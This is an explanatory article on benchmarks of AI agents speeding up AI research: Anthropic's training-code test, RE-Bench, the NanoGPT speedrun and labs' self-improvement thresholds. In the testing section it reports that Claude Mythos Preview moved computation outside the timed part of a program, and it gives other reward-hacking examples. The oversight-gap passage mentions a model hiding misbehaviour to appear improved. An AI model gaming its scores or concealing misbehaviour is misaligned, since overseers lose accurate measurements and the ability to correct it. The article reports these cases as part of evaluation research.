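# Benchmarks of AI systems' ability to speed up AI research

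## What these benchmarks measure and why they exist

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems on the same task. Most benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics or everyday programming, but a smaller group covers the work of building AI. Typically, testers give an AI system a program that trains a small language model and score the system on how much faster it can make the program run. AI companies, academics and independent evaluators use these tests to find out how much of AI research AI can take over, and whether more capable systems would then arrive sooner.

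Most of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that can run code and use tools over many steps towards a goal. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so each result applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind such models into four activities: coming up with ideas and choosing which to pursue, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which lead to new ideas. An idea might be a change to the structure of the network or a different mixture of training text. Designing an experiment mostly involves writing code and collecting data.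 Researchers usually try an idea on small models first, because a small run can finish in hours while a full one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Ideas that hold up go into the large training run, known as pre-training. The model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Developers track the run using the validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text kept out of its training. Chan and colleagues call monitoring large runs particularly tricky because it depends on rules of thumb and on interventions during the run. After pre-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program reinforces whatever earned a high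 score.

All of this work runs in data centres. Their chips run kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Scheduling software assigns jobs to chips, and cooling equipment removes the heat. Slow kernels, idle chips and wasted power reduce the number of experiments a company can afford.

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Benchmarks test engineering far more than research. They cover training code, small training runs, further training of existing models, kernels and, in a few cases, cooling and job scheduling. Full-scale training runs are far too expensive to use as tests. Chan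 and colleagues likewise observe that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and neglect generating and ranking research ideas.

How much this gap matters depends on what AI research consists of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, treats much of it as software engineering, such as finding optimisations in complicated systems, testing changes to training and building interfaces. On that view, the benchmarks cover much of the job. Anthropic, however, reports that its own models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. If so, the existing tests concentrate on the part of the work where AI is already strongest, and their scores will overstate its ability to do AI research as a whole.

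### The form of a test

Most of these tests follow the same format. The testers give the agent starting material, usually working code, some data and access to one or more chips. They set a goal, such as the shortest running time or the lowest validation loss, and add checks that any valid solution must pass. A program computes the score. The testers also limit the hours or computing power the agent may use.

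Within those limits, the agent repeatedly reads the code, makes a change, runs the result, checks the time and decides what to try next. Anthropic, which gives every new model a test of this kind on training code, describes it as a miniature experimental research loop.

The checks are meant to prevent reward hacking, which is raising the measured score without doing what the testers wanted to measure. For example, an agent could "speed up" a training program by training for fewer steps or loading a finished model from disk. Testers also often measure a human baseline, the score skilled people reach on the same task in a stated time. Without one, it is hard to know whether an impressive score reflects a difficult achievement or sloppy starting code.

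Automatic scoring makes a test easy to repeat, so a company can run it on each new model and compare results a year apart. It also narrows the choice of tasks, because it works for measuring how fast code runs but is hard to use for judging whether a research question was worth asking.

Testers commonly report results in one of two ways. The first is the task speedup, the running time of the starting code divided by the running time of the improved code. If the starting code takes 300 seconds and the agent's version takes 60, the task speedup is 5. The second is a normalised score, which places the agent's result on a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution, often one that an expert wrote, scores 1:

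normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting code reaches a validation loss of 3.60, the reference solution reaches 3.20 and the agent reaches 3.30. The agent has closed 0.30 of the 0.40 gap, so it scores 0.75. An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1, and one that does worse than the starting code scores below 0.

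The choice of measure affects how large a gain looks. If the reference solution for the 300-second program runs in 100 seconds, the agent's 60-second version has a task speedup of 5 and a normalised score of 1.2. If the agent then saves another 30 seconds, the task speedup doubles to 10, while the normalised score rises only to 1.35. Even a program that took no time would have a normalised score of 1.5, whereas task speedups can become very large once a program is quick. Task speedups also depend on how slow the starting code was. If the testers had started from a 150-second version, the same 60-second result would count as a speedup of 2.5.

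### Task speedup, uplift and acceleration

Task speedup is easy to confuse with two other quantities, partly because people express all three as multiples. "Five times faster" can describe a program, a research team or a whole field.

Uplift is how much more a researcher or team gets done with AI than without it. A team that completes six projects with AI in the time it would have taken to complete four without it has an uplift of 1.5. Nobody can observe the same team over the same months both with and without AI, so uplift has to come from a controlled experiment or someone's estimate. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, given the difficulty of fitting AI into real work.

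Acceleration is the rate at which AI capabilities improve, divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate more than doubles a year's improvement. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Twice the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is double the normal rate, since log 81 ÷ log 9 = 2.

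Anthropic had to clarify whether its own policy referred to uplift or acceleration. The February 2026 version described compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers pointed out could mean doubling either researchers' productivity (uplift) or progress in capabilities (acceleration). Anthropic (2026) reworded the passage in April to specify capabilities. The distinction matters because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, as Anthropic notes in a footnote.

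A large speedup on one task may not accelerate AI research much, because that task may be only a small share of the work on a new model, and the remaining steps and the supply of chips still limit the overall pace.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because AI progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

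### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems developing their own more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. Others use it more loosely. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* describes the recursive self-improvement Pachocki expects as AI systems increasingly helping to improve the systems that follow them. The process has arguably begun by the loose definition, but not by the strict one. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, 2026). Whether such a loop would sustain itself depends partly on the supply of computing power.

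The main concern is that capabilities could rise faster than people can test and secure the systems that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the danger of new capabilities and risks emerging so quickly that "our current oversight practices are insufficient", including for keeping human control of the AI system.

Chan and colleagues give a more detailed account based on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap because automated researchers would produce more code and decisions for people to review each week, while companies might employ fewer people who know the systems well enough to spot a mistake. Safety research might also gain less from automation than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look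 as if it has improved.

Chan and colleagues also describe effects that would narrow the gap. Researchers who hand over routine coding have more time for oversight, though companies could spend that time on capabilities instead. Automated work leaves extensive logs, which AI systems can help inspect. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know whether these effects would outweigh the ones that widen the gap, and they argue that companies should start measuring both.

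### Why companies run the tests, and the thresholds they have set

Companies run these benchmarks for two reasons. First, the leading developers want to automate their own research, and benchmarks show how far along they are. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Second, the same companies have published safety frameworks committing them to extra precautions once a model's capabilities reach a stated level, so they need a way to notice that level before they pass it. Benchmarks give a reading on the day a model is ready, whereas a change in the overall pace of AI progress takes months to show.

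The thresholds describe uplift, acceleration or the replacement of human researchers, not benchmark scores, so somebody has to judge what a given score implies. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, it conceded that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's current wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026. The threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", concerns AI systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" what "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" do in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the balance of power. Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, on the grounds that this field is easier to assess than others and that acceleration there could bring on the other threats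 very quickly. Either of two conditions is enough:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at costs within a factor of 5.
- AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", and the likely reasons have to do with "the automation of AI R&D".

Anthropic would consider the second condition met if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares that rate with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to a larger staff or more chips.

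Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, defines two levels of "AI Self-improvement". High is a threshold for uplift, which a model reaches if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", and either of two signs suffices. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. High brings stricter security controls. At Critical, OpenAI commits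 to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

This text may soon change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. It was still applying the framework to a new model on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which version 3.0 describes as levels at which a model, without mitigation, "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Machine learning research and development has its own set of these levels. Version 3.1 covers them in the same chapter as misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company had previously treated the two as separate areas of risk, according to *Google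 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack.

The difference between Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five has drawn criticism. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the lagging indicator would let roughly three years of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to act. That is correct if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace equal 35 months at the 2024 pace. The objection does not address the leading indicator, which could take effect earlier. But OpenAI attaches no test or score to "superhuman", and the post is right that the company has not defined a generational improvement beyond the one example, so careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has reached Critical.

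## Speeding up training code on a fixed task

Anthropic gives each new version of Claude, its family of language models, the same program for training a small language model and asks for a faster version. It has published results for eleven models, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Few other tests of AI research work allow a comparison across so many models.

### How the test works

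Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the model does not choose what to work on. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must keep passing the same correctness checks.

Training code can waste time in many places. The processor may sit idle while data load from disk, or the code may repeat a calculation whose result never changes. Removing one delay often exposes another that was too small to notice before, so speeding up the code tends to take many rounds of timing and rewriting.

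Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes the scoring rule. For each attempt, the testers calculate the speedup from the fastest version that passed every check. They run roughly 30 independent attempts, exclude a few invalid ones and average the speedups of the rest.

Averaging the speedups gives a lot of weight to the best attempts. If the starting code takes 520 seconds and a model cuts that to 26 seconds in one attempt and 5.2 seconds in another, the speedups are 20 and 100, so the model scores 60. But the two attempts average 15.6 seconds, which is only about 33 times faster than the starting code.

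The correctness checks alone do not catch everything. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there. Anthropic excluded attempts that failed validation, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts by hand.

### Results from May 2025 to July 2026

In its June 2026 essay on AI building itself, Anthropic reported average speedups of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x, and concluded that Claude had become superhuman at this part of research in under a year.

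The individual figures are less certain than the essay suggests. While testing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found a bug that had affected every earlier run. Training time depends on the main processor (CPU) of the virtual machine that runs the test, but the testers had not specified one, so each run used whichever of several types was assigned. In June 2026 Anthropic reran the test for ten models on a single processor configuration. The table shows the earlier published values, as listed by Anthropic, next to the new ones.

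| Model | Earlier published speedup | June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 3.95x |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.84x | 3.34x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.55x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 16.45x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09x | 30.75x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33x | 35.52x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42x | 60.81x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77x | 50.67x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64x |
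| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61x |

Claude Opus 5 came out after the re-run and reached 68.54x, according to its own system card from Anthropic.

The well-known 52x, which is not in the table, comes from the April 2026 system card, where Anthropic reported 51.91x for Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic listed that earlier value as 42.42x without explaining the difference, then measured 60.81x on the fixed processor. Given these three official figures, it is safer to read "52x" as roughly 40x to 60x.

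Claude Opus 4.6 has a smaller mismatch, 30.09x in the June list against 34x in April, probably because Anthropic retested it after finding an error in its harness. The harness had limited the model to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, although some models could handle a million.

These corrections do not change the overall trend. Claude Mythos Preview's speedup is about 15 times Claude Opus 4's in the re-run, compared with about 17 times in the figures first printed for the two models. The corrections do affect the comparison with people. Opus 4 originally scored well below the human mark of 4x, but on the fixed processor it practically matches that mark. Anthropic left the human mark unchanged, though a person's code might also have scored higher after the hardware change.

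Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found from records of the attempts that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimisation because it judged the result sufficient. Its best attempts came close to the best from Opus 4.7. The score evidently depends on persistence as well as skill, and a model with a low average may be capable of a higher one.

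The three highest scores, all between 60x and 70x, are also only about a second apart in running time. From a starting time of 520 seconds, Claude Mythos Preview's average speedup corresponds to 8.6 seconds, Claude Opus 5's to 7.6 and Claude Mythos 5's to 7.5.

### Why the starting code matters

Anthropic warns in a footnote to its essay that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that readers should not take the figure as a speedup of real-world training.

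For example, if a model's finished program takes 10 seconds, the speedup is 52x over starting code that took 520 seconds, 13x over code that took 130 seconds, and 2x over code that took 20 seconds. The person who wrote the 20-second version had already made most of the improvement, so the model gets credit only for the rest.

Anthropic has since provided direct evidence of this. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a harder version of the test that starts from code it has already optimised:

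| Model | Original version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61x | 8.36x |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54x | 14.19x |

Mythos 5's speedup multiple was 88% lower on the harder version than on the original, and Opus 5's was 79% lower. The harder version also separates two models that are effectively tied on the original, which suggests the original is now too easy to distinguish the strongest models.

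The starting code is probably not the only reason for the drop. If the optimised code ran five times as fast as the original, it would take 104 seconds instead of 520. Opus 5's final code would then have taken 7.3 seconds, about the same as the 7.6 seconds it reached from the slow code. Mythos 5's would have taken 12.4 seconds, compared with 7.5 from the slow code. No other assumed speed for the optimised code would make each model's final time the same from both starting points. Anthropic also changed the instructions to what it calls a "neutral prompt", which may have contributed to the drop. Models that keep optimising when told to may stop earlier without that encouragement, as Opus 4.8 did.

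The harder version is probably closer to real training, because companies that spend heavily on computing power have every reason to tune their code before an AI model works on it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model in the shortest time, also starts from tuned code, since each record becomes the code that the next entrant has to beat. But even the harder version uses a small model, whereas a frontier training run has to coordinate thousands of chips. As the bug in the original test showed, a change of CPU could also shift the scores noticeably, whereas frontier training does most of its arithmetic on specialised AI chips.

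Comparisons between models largely avoid the problem because every model in the re-run had the same starting code, checks and processor. Anthropic recommends relying on these comparisons instead of the absolute multiple. Claude Opus 4's average speedup is equivalent to cutting the running time to a quarter of the original, and Claude Mythos Preview's to cutting it to less than 2%. Mythos Preview therefore removed far more of the inefficiency than Opus 4 did a year earlier, however inefficient the starting code was.

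### The other tasks in the suite

The training-code test is one of six in what Anthropic called "Internal AI research evaluation suite 1" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The others are:

- optimising kernels
- forecasting time series
- a text-based reinforcement learning task
- reinforcement learning for a quadruped (a four-legged walker)
- a "novel compiler" task, a compiler being a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

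Anthropic used the suite for "rule-out" evaluations. If a model failed the tasks, the company could be confident that the model lacked the abilities it would probably need to accelerate AI research meaningfully. But a model could do well on every task and still be unable to do a researcher's job.

For each task, Anthropic set one or more thresholds in "hours of human effort equivalent". The next table gives the thresholds for four of the tasks, with scores that Anthropic published in 2026.

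| Task and measure | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels: best speedup on the hard task | 399x | 431x | 449x | 4x = 1 hour; 200x = 8 hours; 300x = 40 hours |
| Forecasting: mean squared error, lower is better | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Quadruped: highest score | 30.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 | above 12 = 4 hours |
| Novel compiler: complex tests passed | 77.2% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% = 40 hours |

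Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 pass every threshold in the table except the compiler threshold. Claude Opus 5 misses both that threshold and the forecasting threshold, which Mythos Preview passed in April. Opus 5's forecasting error is about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, which was 5.71. Anthropic considers Opus 5 roughly equal to Mythos 5 in AI research ability, so rankings on a single task are evidently not a reliable guide to which model is stronger overall.

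The choice of harness had a large effect on the kernel task score. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190x with the standard harness and 427x with an experimental one. The older Claude Opus 4.5 reached 252x with the standard harness, so someone who saw only the standard results could wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse at writing kernels.

Anthropic's second internal suite has a threshold of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 just passed it with 0.604, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.65. Anthropic no longer publishes scores for tasks with a fixed maximum because recent models all do about equally well on them.

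Once models pass nearly every threshold in the suite, their scores can no longer rule out that they have reached the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic accepts this and continues to publish the scores only so that people can compare models. It now judges whether a model has reached the policy threshold mainly from its staff's experience of working with the model, together with measures of the overall pace of progress.

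### What the human comparison supports

Claude Mythos Preview's 52x speedup is 13 times the 4x speedup a person reaches, which means the model's finished program runs 13 times as fast as the person's. If the original program takes 520 seconds, the person's version takes 130 seconds and the model's takes 10. This ratio doesn't measure how many people it would take to write the model's program, so it doesn't show that the model does the work of 13 researchers.

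Speedups do not add up across people, so there is no reason to expect thirteen people who each reach 4x to produce a 52x program together. If they work separately and make the same improvements, they end up with thirteen programs that each take about 130 seconds. If they all find completely different improvements that combine perfectly, the speedups multiply to 4 to the power of 13, or about 67 million. A real team would land somewhere between those extremes, because some improvements overlap and others interfere with each other.

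A 52x speedup is better thought of as a series of successive improvements. Three fourfold improvements in a row give 64x, so 52x is slightly less than three of them. This still isn't enough to work out how long a person would need, because later improvements can be much easier or much harder than the first.

On the kernel task, the speedup rises unevenly with human effort. Anthropic estimates that a person can get a 4x speedup in one hour, 200x in eight hours and 300x in forty. For the training code, Anthropic gives no human estimate above 4x, so we can't tell from the published figures whether a skilled person could reach 52x within a week, or at all.

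Anthropic's essay also gives the hours a person would need but not how long Claude worked, how much computing power it used, or how many people attempted the task. The phrase "human effort equivalent" in the system cards sounds more like an estimate than a record of timed attempts. The test does support the claim that recent models produce much faster code on this task than Anthropic would expect from a skilled person in a working day. How much time this saves a researcher depends on how often such tasks come up.

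### RE-Bench and the effect of the time limit

A stronger comparison would give people and agents the same problems and the same amount of time, and score their work along the way. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an earlier attempt at this in 2024, called RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark).

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended tasks in machine learning engineering, according to its entry in CodeSOTA, an online catalogue of benchmarks. The agent has up to eight hours and must run real experiments, which can mean training models, analysing data and trying several approaches. Better solutions earn higher scores, whereas many coding benchmarks only record whether a solution passes or fails.

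The main measure is a normalised score, which lets testers average tasks measured in different units, such as seconds and validation loss. Normalising also prevents one task with very slow starting code from dominating the average, as a 400x kernel speedup would if testers averaged it directly with a 4x speedup on another task.

The most important finding, as CodeSOTA summarises it, was that the frontier models of late 2024 stopped making much progress after about two hours of independent work, whereas human experts continued to improve. Whether models or humans do better can therefore depend on the time limit.

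Suppose an agent scores 0.5 after two hours and 0.55 after eight, while a person scores 0.2 and 0.8. The agent is far ahead at two hours but far behind at eight, so a report that gave only one of these results would be correct but misleading.

Both patterns have plausible explanations. An agent can read a program and write a first improvement within minutes, while a person may spend the first hour or more getting to know the code. That knowledge later helps the person understand why an approach failed and choose a better one. An agent that keeps making small variations on its first idea will soon run out of improvements. CodeSOTA describes this weakness as a gap in reliability over long periods of work.

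The time limit therefore affects what a human baseline means. Anthropic's mark of 4x in four to eight hours describes only one part of a person's progress. If people improve slowly at first and faster later, as they seem to on Anthropic's kernel task, a comparison at four hours will favor the model more than one at forty. Testers can also divide an agent's time differently, for example by giving it one eight-hour attempt or by keeping the best of four two-hour attempts. If an agent stops improving after two hours, the four short attempts are likely to give the higher score. This is much less practical with people, because they remember their earlier attempts.

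The plateau at two hours was found in models from late 2024, and there is good reason to doubt that it still applies. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, twice the longest time limit in RE-Bench. On Anthropic's own suite, the same model passed every threshold set at four or eight hours of human effort.

There is less direct evidence on how current models perform on RE-Bench itself. CodeSOTA's entry lists no model scores, so it cannot show whether the benchmark still distinguishes between the strongest models. METR's more recent work suggests that much harder tasks are necessary. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some centred on research and development, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In comments that Anthropic published, METR concluded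 that it needed to develop more hard tasks before testing alone could establish one.

Longer tasks make human baselines expensive. Each attempt at an eight-hour task takes a skilled engineer a full working day, and each attempt at a forty-hour task takes a week. Testers need several attempts per task because people's skill varies a lot. As the tasks that still challenge the best models get longer, measured human baselines will probably become rarer, and more comparisons will depend on estimates like Anthropic's.

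## Public speed records: the NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests can reduce the cost of measuring human baselines, because people have already done the work and logged their results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can try to train a small language model faster than the current record holder. The log covers two years of work by dozens of people, so an evaluator can start an AI agent from any point in it and compare its progress with what people did next.

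### How the contest works

Entrants compete to train a model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The loss is measured on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The target loss is about the same as that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first entry in the Ecosyste.ms copy of the contest's rules is a 45-minute run from May 2024 that used llm.c, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

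Entrants start from the current record and must keep the same data and hardware, but they can change almost everything else, including the network's structure, the training schedule and the kernels.

The same code can take slightly longer on one machine than on another, so the contest credits entrants with the improvement they measure on their own machine. In an example from METR (2026), the official record was 86.10 seconds, but an entrant who reran the code measured 86.74. The entrant's improved version took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, a saving of 0.52. The contest's maintainer verified the saving and subtracted it from the official time, for a new record of 85.58 seconds.

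Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a task speedup of about 31. In a July talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) reported 84 records and a best time of 1.32 minutes.

### Where the 31-fold speedup came from

In April 2026, a researcher at METR reviewed all 77 records with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and classified each by the depth and origin of its main idea. The ratings are one person's judgement, so the boundaries between neighbouring classes are imprecise.

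METR classified changes into four levels of depth. A shallow change means upgrading a library or tuning a setting, and a moderate one takes some expertise to adapt. A deep change is a novel idea or an unexpected borrowing from another area, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely. Deep changes and breakthroughs account for a speedup of only about 1.5x, while shallow and moderate changes together account for roughly 21x. In record 12, for example, an entrant gained 30% largely by moving the code to FlexAttention, a newly released software library.

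The classification by origin has three classes:

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Someone applied a technique directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a library of fast kernels | 6.7x |
| Adapted | Someone modified existing work significantly | Skip connections borrowed from U-Net, an image-processing network | 3.0x |
| Invented | The core idea arose in the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6x |

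These speedups multiply. Starting from 45 minutes, the imported ideas alone would cut the time to about 6.7 minutes. Adding the adapted ideas would cut it to 2.2 minutes, and adding the invented ones would cut it to 1.4. The product, 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6, is about 32, which matches the overall 31x apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count equally, imported ideas supplied over half of the progress and invented ideas about a seventh.

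Much of the 31x therefore came from updating old code with published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, set up to January 2025, but a third of the later records were inventions. METR estimates that the labour cost of a 1% speedup also rose, from about $200 before roughly record 19 to about $2,500 after it. The early figure is low partly because it excludes the work of the researchers who developed the borrowed techniques.

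The later gains came from both research and engineering. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the main improvements from one stretch of 2025, with rough estimates of the seconds each saved. By these estimates, changes to the model and its training saved a total of 19 seconds, and engineering changes such as faster kernels and data loading saved 9.

### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that sets how much to raise or lower each of the model's weights after each batch of text. Most of the weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. The raw update to a matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, so the model learns slowly in the weak ones. Muon, the optimiser introduced with record 3, evens out these strengths before applying the update, a step called orthogonalisation.

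Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it by applying a simple formula several times, a method known as Newton–Schulz iteration. One version replaces each strength x with

2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

After five rounds, directions that started with strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a strength of about 1.00. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly. According to SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan*, a summary of the contest's code, Muon is about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as Adam, another widely used optimiser, which means a model reaches the same loss with about two-thirds of the training text.

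The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger language models, later adopted Muon. The contest's model is hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model, and an improvement that helps at one size can disappear at another. Muon shows that an idea from a training run of a few minutes can carry over to much larger models. It is less useful for estimating how often this happens, because Muon is famous for having carried over. Bakouch notes that people in the speedrun community often say the contest's methods fail at larger scale.

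### The four records that credit AI agents

By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a human contributor. All four agents were specialised systems that teams had built for research and optimisation. *Aster (2026)*, the paper on one of them, gives the size of the first three gains:

- **Record 32:** Hiverge improved the way the eight chips share the work and adjusted the network's skip connections, for a gain of 1.3%.
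- **Record 60:** Locus, built by the company Intology, merged part of the loss calculation into a single kernel, for a gain of 0.9%.
- **Record 69:** Aster changed how kernels load data from memory and removed repeated calculations. In eight iterations it cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6%.
- **Record 72:** Station, built by Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate (the size of the steps by which the weights change) and began training on shorter passages of text. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

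These gains are typical in size. Since about record 19, entrants have cut the training time by 57% over about 60 records, an average of about 1.3% per record.

METR rated none of the four as deep and classed all of them as imported or adapted. METR points out that four randomly chosen recent human records might look much the same, so these ratings are only weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. As a rough calculation, if a third of recent records are inventions, the chance that four random ones include none is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%.

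The record list also suffers from survivorship bias, because most attempts fail and the list includes only those that worked. It doesn't show how many attempts each record took. One contributor told METR that he had tried about 30 ideas over three days before one produced record 58. Another record took 25 hours, of which about 20 went on exploration that mostly failed. METR learned this by asking, but the teams behind the four agents have not disclosed how much computing power they used, and nobody outside those teams knows how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

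Evaluators can avoid these problems by running agents themselves from a known starting point and reporting the failures as well.

### Reproducing past records in 2025

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether agents could reproduce speedups that people had already achieved. It turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent received the code of one record and tried to match the speed of the next. Some agents also received hints about the improvement, given as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a plain-text description, a short mock paper, or a combination of these.

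The normalised score was the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovered, with the next human record as the reference solution.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 or before, with five ways of organising the search for improvements. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best result, 46%, came from OpenAI's o3-mini with all three kinds of hint. Two of the models did slightly worse on the record that depended on FlexAttention, which they had probably never seen, when they were given documentation for it.

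The agents did worst when they had to build on their own code. Starting from the original program, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement. On the second step, it recovered about 20% when it started from its own output, compared with about 60% when it started from the human record. Continuing from its own code, it recovered nothing on the third step.

All these models are now far behind the frontier, so the 46% figure is mainly a historical baseline. Even in 2025, it measured only reproduction, which Zhao and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for doing research.

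### Improving on recent records in 2026

In July 2026, METR published an experiment that compared the cost of progress by agents and by people. To estimate the cost for people, it interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, which works out to about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind every record gave a similar figure after METR corrected them against the interviews. METR settled on 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1%. On the same basis, all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 came to about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

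METR calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they probably understate the effort because they exclude background reading and discussion. Even so, few AI tests have a human baseline that took more than a thousand hours of skilled work.

METR then gave six agents, each running a different model, the code for record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. METR reran the agents' solutions many times to separate real gains from lucky timings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished in the reruns. The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, equivalent to one or two typical human records. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

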